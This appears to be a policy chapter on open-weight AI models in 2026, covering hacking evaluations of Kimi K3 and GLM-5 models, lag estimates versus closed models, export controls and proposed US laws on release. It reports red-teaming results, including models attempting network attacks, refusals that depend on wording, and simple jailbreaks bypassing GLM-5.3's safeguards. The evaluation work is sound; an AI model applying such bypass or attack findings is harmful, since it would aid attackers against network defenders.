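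**Separate regimes linked by crosswalks** are roughly what exists now. There is a reasonable case for keeping them while the science is unsettled, since countries can try different rules and one country's mistake does not spread to all. Voters in different countries may also want different limits. But this arrangement leaves most of the work to those who have to comply. A large company can pay people to track four frameworks, while the 30B project would need a volunteer willing to do it whenever one changed.

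For misuse of open weights, the reporting form is the best place to start, because it does not require agreement on acceptable risk or on how to test. Mutual recognition could follow for tests that several institutes have repeated successfully. ISO could standardise the form fairly early and set limits on risk once there is better evidence for them. The Network could publish a first version of the form much sooner than ISO, provided it also invited comments from open-source developers and non-member countries.

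## The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, on 16 July 2026, with the weights to follow by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute and the US centre, then still called CAISI, published a joint assessment of it on 23 July, seven days after the launch; an ISO standard takes about three years. This left four days to act on the findings before the weights were due.

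The two institutes worked outside the Network's multi-country exercises, and they tested only hacking.

### Two tests of hacking

The first test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that software checks for 16 milestones, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. The score is the share of available milestones the model reaches, so a model can earn a respectable score without completing any attack.

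The second test, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

The table shows the results from UK AISI and CAISI. The exact ExploitBench percentages come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June.

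| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model achieved full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Progress through the 32-step attack | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in.

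One success in ten attempts is weak evidence, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). The British institute estimated that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so 22 attempts at a similar price would cost around $1,000. On a real network, though, someone might well notice the first few attempts.

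K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. An attacker would not even have to train its refusals away first.

### What the comparison leaves out

The institutes tested the American models with their filters switched off to measure their full capabilities, but ordinary customers get the filtered versions. A criminal with a normal account might therefore get more help from K3 than from an American model that scored more than twice as high, a possibility that matters at least as much for misuse risk as the ranking does.

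Because of the way K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their usual tests. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, and it has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. Small changes in set-up also affect the scores. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment but 21.4% in the US centre's report on that model, finished two weeks earlier. A three-point difference is too small to explain the gap between K3 and the leading American models, but it is more than a third of the eight-point gap between K3 and GLM-5.2.

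The simulated network had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a path through it. The results do not cover biological weapons, fraud or sexual imagery. The institutes did the work before the weights were public, so the results also do not cover versions of the model that people have retrained since.

K3 did better on general tests than on hacking, and The Decoder offers a possible reason. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it trained K3 on the answers of Anthropic's closed model Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain few good examples of hacking. If this is right, filters on a closed model also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones. But the explanation is speculative, and another Chinese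 model soon did much better at hacking.

### How to count the months

Policymakers usually want to know how many months open models are behind closed ones. The simplest method is to find the closed model that performs about as well as an open one and compare their release dates. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, does this with two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 4.3 months earlier according to Import AI (2026). In the simulated network, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute's estimate of four to seven months comes from these two separate results, so the range is not a margin of error. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of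 that kind.

The US centre puts all models on one scale, using a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures. In points,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *A*)/400)),

where *A* is the model's ability and *D* the task's difficulty. An extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

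In CAISI's spring 2026 assessment, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that GPT-5.5 would solve half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. To convert the gap in points into months, CAISI draws a trend line through the best American models' scores by release date and finds when the line passed the Chinese model's score. By this measure, V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

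| Who estimated it | Open model | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects combined | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General ability | 4 months |
| British institute, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| British institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | About 4 months |
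| British institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking tests combined | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of tests explains a lot of the spread. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind, because the company had picked benchmarks on which its model did well. The centre had fixed its list in advance and included tests that are not public, so developers could not have trained on the questions. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two across many models. It also warns that tests can overstate the gap, since a careless hosting company can make an open model perform worse than it should.

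A lag in months can also look steady while the gap in ability is growing. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the British institute had ever measured. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, before those jumps, so its four-month lag did not indicate how soon an open model would match the April models, as the institute pointed out.

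The lag also does not account for price. A full run through the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### What defenders can do with the time

UK AISI calls the lag between closed and open models "preparation time". People who maintain important software can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before an open model of similar ability becomes available to everyone else. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview, which it gave first to a limited group of trusted defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's website.

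Once a flaw is found, somebody has to write the repair and everybody else has to install it. A hospital cannot rewrite the software it buys, but it can install updates sooner, take old machines off the internet and keep backups that an intruder can't reach. Installing updates quickly matters more than it used to, because a model can use a published fix to work out where the flaw is, as in Epoch AI's Firefox test.

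Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help fight off the July intrusion into its systems. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated because hospitals can't change tactics within a week, as criminal gangs can. Both points can be true, since most hospitals lack the staff that a company like Hugging Face has to put a new model to work during an attack.

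### Two models from Z.ai

GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so the US centre could examine it much more thoroughly than K3. The centre downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran the model on its own servers and repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that its set-up was correct.

The findings on safeguards show that GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how a request was worded. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when testers added well-known jailbreaks. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve much the same kind of work but don't state a malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI did not test a copy with the refusals removed, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

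Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download on 16 June. The centre finished its assessment on 8 July and published a summary on 17 July, a month after the release. The findings could still help users and defenders, but they came too late to affect the release.

Z.ai itself delayed releasing the weights of the next model, GLM-5.3. When it launched the model on 14 August, it warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the warning that day. Selected security partners evaluated the model during the delay. Z.ai then published the weights, accepting that it could not control what people did with them.

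GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, against 32.2% for K3, which had led the open models for about a month. Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2's base model, and eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company attributed all of the improvement to further training. This is a problem for anyone who relies on an assessment of published weights, because anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 and could afford enough training could, in a sense, already have more than doubled its score. Few people could afford that, but OpenAI's 2025 finding that extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking clearly does not hold for every model.

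Several groups tested GLM-5.3 after its release:

- The US centre published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.
- Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own filtered models.
- The security firm Irregular had it attempt 13 complicated attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading closed ones (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).
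- Japan's AI safety institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous. But the American, Japanese and Irregular results all support its view that GLM-5.3 was a large step for open models. Nobody has independently confirmed Anthropic's figures on safeguards.

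The two-week delay was useful but short. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai's public register on 18 August listed 2,436 flaws that the company had found in other people's software. The company had disclosed 53 and was keeping the other 2,383 confidential, presumably to give the software's makers the usual 90 days or so to fix them. Many were probably still unfixed ten days later, when the weights were due for release and other people could start using the same model to look for them.

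### What the assessment changed

The K3 assessment does not seem to have changed the release. Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms.

UK AISI and CAISI describe no contact with Moonshot in their account of the work, and there is no public sign that they consulted the company about the tests or the results. They may have had good reasons not to involve it, since a developer that helps arrange a test can also influence it. But only Moonshot could have strengthened K3's safeguards before the upload, and four days would have been very little time to do it.

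Moonshot was very probably also the only party outside the Chinese government that could have delayed the release. Neither institute can forbid a release. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly exclude open models, and the European Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August, six days after the weights were due. A hosting platform could have refused to host the files, but Moonshot could have put them on its own website.

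Even a body with the power to stop K3 would have needed a rule for deciding. K3 would have passed under a limit of "no full code execution on any ExploitBench task" but failed under a limit of "no complete run through the simulated network", because it completed that run in one of ten attempts. The institutes had announced neither kind of limit beforehand, so officials could read the results as reassuring or alarming. K3 was moderately better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which had been online for a month, so its marginal risk was a weak reason for an emergency delay but a reasonable one for warning the people who defend networks.

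The warning reached the public through the institutes' websites and the technology press. It is much less clear whether it reached the people who host and run K3, since the institutes announced no notice to hosting platforms. Somebody who downloads a quantised copy from a stranger's page six months later may never hear of the assessment. They also could not check whether it applied to their copy, because the institutes published no hashes of the model they tested. The British institute planned to test K3 again once the weights were released, which would make it possible to link the results to the files much more firmly.

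The assessment gave other developers a public baseline. ExploitBench is free to use, so the volunteers working on the 30B model could run it before release and compare their model's score with K3's 32%.

### Safety testing or national rivalry

The US centre, CAISI, has a stated mandate to assess the models of "adversary" countries, and critics can also point to how it presents its results. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek listed first the finding that the Chinese models lagged American ones "in performance, cost, security and adoption", though adoption has no obvious place in a safety test. NIST introduced the evaluation of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking with remarks on the growing depth of China's AI industry. If the purpose is to show that America is ahead, Chinese developers have little reason to cooperate, and users in Kenya or Brazil could reasonably doubt the findings.

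There are good replies to the charge of bias. The best open-weight models now come from China, so anyone testing the best ones will mostly test Chinese models. The centre chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before it had the results, which makes it harder to pick tests that favour American companies. It has also published findings favourable to Chinese models. V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking attempts better than other open models did. For K3, the British institute shared responsibility for the results, and its separate tests had also put open models several months behind.

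The critics have a stronger case against the comparison than against the measurements. The US centre plots American models against Chinese ones, while the British institute plots closed models against open ones. The British chart is more useful for judging misuse risk, because a criminal can download open American weights as easily as Chinese ones and remove the safeguards from either.

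## Export controls and proposed limits on open release, June to December 2026

Neither the British institute nor the US centre could have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3. Export controls are an older power that governments have over technology crossing their borders. In 2026 the United States used them on AI models for the first time, and China drafted rules for its own models. Export controls can work on a file that a company keeps secret, but they are poorly suited to one that its owner wants to give away.

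### Published weights under American export law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology as well as physical goods. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export, and releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

The regulations do not cover what is already public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that section 734.7 exempts widely distributed software, and it links the exemption to the constitutional protection of free speech. The exemption is also practical, because a foreign army can download a published file whatever American law requires.

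In early 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the list of export-controlled items. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that it exempted published models, meaning those the public could get and freely pass on. A developer could therefore have avoided the control by publishing the weights. BIS rescinded the rule in May 2025, and no entry on the list has named model weights since.

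If the 30B project approved each downloader by hand, or chose a licence that limited how people could pass the model on, officials might argue that the model did not count as "published". Either measure would make misuse slightly harder but could weaken the project's legal position.

### The order on Anthropic's closed models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably identify its users' nationalities, so it took both models offline for everyone. They stayed offline for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*.

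The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Officials said a tester had bypassed Fable's guardrails against cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

It is doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the weights. BIS explained in 2016 that technology is not released merely because someone could access it. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by distillation. According to the Harvard Law Review, this is unconvincing because programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet showing the program to a foreigner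 in the United States is not a deemed export. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order.

Weights are a much simpler case for export control. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them the "cleanest fit" because they are the technology itself. The doubts about the Anthropic order therefore do little to reduce the legal risk for contributors who send each other unpublished weights.

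### Contributors who share a model before release

Suppose a contributor in California sends a half-trained copy of the 30B model to colleagues in Nairobi and Munich, and gives another to an Indian student in the same office. If the regulations cover the file, the first two transfers are exports and the third is a deemed export. The transfers probably need no licence at present, because weights are not on the control list, though separate restrictions on particular countries and users still apply. American law also exempts fundamental research intended for publication. This might protect a volunteer project, but it is unclear whether training a large model counts as fundamental research.

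A BIS letter like the one sent to Anthropic could change the legal position immediately. BIS could not address it to the project, which is not a legal entity, but it could write to an American maintainer or to a firm that lends the project processors. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights might exclude some of the researchers a company needs to fix a dangerous model. Such a control could exclude nearly everyone in a project with volunteers in 25 countries.

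A DiLoCo run would be even harder to control, because every site holds a complete copy of the model. If BIS ordered the American sites to stop, the other sites could continue training from the weights that the American sites had helped to produce.

Export law also gives projects a reason to publish their weights quickly and skip testing if they fear a letter restricting their exports. Sending the weights to ten foreign testers means ten exports, while uploading them publicly may take the model outside the regulations. Officials could reduce this problem by promising not to restrict transfers for safety tests.

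Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. For a distributed project that trains in a data centre, the most obvious chokepoint is the supply of processors. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup Not an Overhaul* warns that sweeping rules could break up international research and push the work into countries with looser ones, where regulators would see less of it.

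### China's draft controls

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) said the options went as far as barring public release. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* stressed that there were only reported meetings and an unofficial proposal from legal scholars at that stage, and no regulation.

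In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for more open source and for stronger safeguards against losing control of AI. Many listeners noticed only the call for open source. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

The ministry published its draft jointly with the science ministry on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies to China's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Of the 40, it would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited technologies include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work.

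AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) sets out how the draft treats different ways of sharing a model.

| What a Chinese developer does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use a model through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Deploys a model abroad that contains restricted technology | Inside the controls |
| Exports open-source technology | Simplified licensing |
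| Passes on technology already public through an open-source release or academic paper | Outside the controls |

How the last two rows fit together for a new model is unclear. Before its first upload, the model is not yet public, so the developer might need a licence, even if only a simple one. Once the files are online, the exemption would seem to cover every later copy. On that reading, Beijing could refuse permission before the first upload, which is the last point at which refusal could make much difference. American law has no routine check of this kind.

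The ministry says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, such as systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. It also says the revision is routine and not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). CNAS nevertheless saw a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights.

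Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and there was no sign of a final list by early December. Under the one part that already applies, exporters have had to register certain technology transfers in advance since 16 October (EconoTimes, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, 2026). Chinese contributors to the 30B model might therefore have to register before sending unpublished work to contributors in other countries, if it involves a listed technology.

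Webster has little doubt that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, with or without the catalogue. Beijing has probably held back because open releases bring Chinese companies users, investment and goodwill, while the risks of hacking have so far seemed tolerable. Officials may also expect American developers, who are some months ahead, to encounter any new danger first. A demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might lead officials to intervene, though they could require developers to filter training data instead of banning release.

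### The industry letter of July 2026

American companies worried that the US government would restrict open weights. On 24 July, the day after the K3 assessment, they published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 250 organisations eventually signed, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, EleutherAI, Nous Research and Prime Intellect. Some of them have run open or distributed projects.

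OpenAI and Google added their names a few days late, after their absence had become news. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic did not sign but said it opposed a ban. Masnick accused the company of wanting to forbid everything that makes open-weight models good.

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue against prohibition because defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and outsiders can examine an open model for faults that might stay hidden in a closed one. They add that closed models can also leak or fail, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

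The letter asks policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". It also defends distillation as a normal technique, but accepts targeted action against unlawful copying. Shared testing tools would help the 30B project directly. But the signatories propose no test that a model should pass before release, and no level of danger at which a developer should withhold the weights. Many of them sell chips, cloud services or products built on free models, so they would lose money if governments set such a level.

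They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard makes sense for fraud but not for biological weapons, because the first demonstrated harm could be catastrophic.

### The case for a limit

Supporters of a limit can base their case on the risks the signatories admit. If nobody can recall a model after release, restricting it is only useful before release. A government could restrict only the few open models above a stated level of ability, for example those that reliably complete a simulated attack on a defended network. The 30B model would probably never come near such a limit.

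Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June that governments should be able to block any frontier model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. Rozenshtein recounts that Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Days later, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter, which was not based on any published standard.

Officials would find it hard to decide which models to restrict. CNAS warns that tests for dangerous abilities are still unreliable, and that a dangerous model that passed would spread worldwide. Officials might also wrongly block a harmless model, but they could correct that mistake later.

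The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that restricting access to a model keeps others from gaining the same abilities. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, yet within weeks the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results by running older open models together on the same code. This is a good reason to test models in combination as well as individually. It is weaker evidence that restricting access is useless, because the firms had experts and may have found it easier to search code in which Mythos had already found flaws.

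Z.ai got GLM-5.3's much better hacking scores by training an older base model further. A limit on open release would therefore have to cover what an attacker with a stated budget could turn the weights into, which is far more expensive to test than the model as released. The limit would also be easier to justify as a delay than as a permanent ban. If a model is dangerous mainly because it finds software flaws, six months might be enough for defenders to fix the worst ones, though no comparable fix exists for most people's vulnerability to a new virus.

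### Three bills in Congress

Three American proposals would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Rep. Lori Trahan and four others on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and Trahan has since revised it. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act followed around early December. The table draws on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and on the definitions in California's SB 53, which is already law.

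| | Who tests the model | Power over release | Likely effect on the 30B project |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Probably none |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval first | Depends on which models count as advanced |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Depends on which models count as frontier |
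| California's SB 53 | The developer | None | None |

Hashim and colleagues describe no separate rule for open weights in any of the federal bills. A licensing system such as MONITOR's would still affect open models most, because their developers need a decision before uploading the weights and cannot withdraw them afterwards. A company with a closed model can offer it to a few customers while waiting for a decision, and can withdraw it if something goes wrong.

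Congress could make the law much clearer. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a Senate bill, expressly counted an open-source release as deployment. Its definition of a developer included anyone who substantially modified an advanced system, so it could have applied to someone unconnected to the original developer who retrained one.

The FRONTIER Act's effect on volunteers is the easiest to assess. Its sponsors wanted it to cover only the handful of companies that spend heavily on research, one of them said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July version would let officials raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. The summary mentions no power to lower them. A small project that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model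 could therefore stay outside the law.

The SAFE AI Act draft is the strictest proposal. Evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, but the 30B project has no office where evaluators could work. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This seems to fit an agent that breaks into a computer by mistake better than a model that does what a fraudster intended. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately.

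An emergency order would do little about a foreign open model. The US government cannot order someone in Beijing to stop an upload, and could probably only order American platforms not to carry the files. The same would be true if the only maintainers of the 30B model who had the password lived in Kenya and Germany. If one of them lived in Ohio, that person would be by far the easiest to reach with an order, whatever their role in the project.

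### California and New York

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so state laws matter even if Congress acts. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning by the developer. Under the definitions in Counsel Stack, a developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The project has no revenue, and the 30B model is far below the computing threshold. Even Llama 3 405B would not reach that threshold. A large foreign company could meet both tests, but California would struggle to enforce the law against a developer whose only presence in the state was a downloadable file.

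AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups New York's RAISE Act with the laws of California and Illinois as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The state laws require large developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks and for protecting weights from theft, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. These duties could reveal that a company was about to publish a dangerous open model, but they would reveal nothing about a volunteer project, because a project with no revenue could not be a large developer.

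### When only one country restricts release

The R Street Institute argues that American restrictions move users to foreign models. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the order against Anthropic, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. On 14 June the city of Rio de Janeiro released an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Lawfare. Both developers must have started work well before the order, so the timing is weak evidence that it caused either release. But a company in Jakarta or Nairobi has a clear reason to prefer a model it can run on its own computer, because Washington can cut off its access to an American service.

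A simple model shows how much a national ban could achieve. Suppose, using invented figures, that Chinese open models trail the closed frontier by 6 months, American ones by 10 and the rest of the world's by 24. Attackers can use the best open model from any country that still allows release, so

time for defenders = the shortest lag among countries that allow release.

| Who restricts strong open models | Time for defenders |
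|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 months |
| The United States only | 6 months |
| China only | 10 months |
| Both | 24 months |

An American ban alone achieves nothing here, because the best open models are Chinese. A Chinese ban alone helps somewhat, but a joint ban helps most and requires only two governments to agree. Real development is similarly concentrated. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a count of 96 significant models from 2025, of which 59 came from the United States, 35 from China, and one each from France and Britain.

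This is a good reply to the claim that restriction is hopeless, but it does not support restriction by the United States alone. The 24 months would probably shrink too, since users who lost Chinese and American models would have more reason to pay for French or Japanese ones. Developers anywhere could also keep improving the weights already online. Just Security concludes that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed once developers on every continent share and adapt open models.

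Limits on release would harm contributors sooner than users. If China required a licence to release the 30B model and Germany did not, the German volunteers could upload it, but their Chinese colleagues might have broken the law by helping. The project could exclude Chinese contributors or follow the strictest country's rules for everyone. It would do best to check each country's rules before training, while people can still leave without abandoning a finished model.

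A restriction abroad could leave the safety institutes with fewer models to test. If Beijing kept the strongest models at home, fewer criminals would have them, but American and British officials would also know less about what those models could do. The institutes might need export licences to exchange unpublished weights with each other, unless their governments made an exception.

Hedlin wants the United States to build strong open models of its own, partly to make an agreement with China easier. If only China publishes such models, an American proposal for common safety rules may look like an attempt to hold back a competitor, whereas if both countries publish them, both give something up by accepting the rules. Hedlin suggests that Washington promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. The Manhattan Institute's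 *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) instead proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights.

The money could make open models safer if the standards included tests on retrained copies. It could also improve the most capable open models and give defenders less time. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. AsiaOne does not mention any agreement on open release, but each government can use the channel to warn the other about a model that people in both countries can already download.
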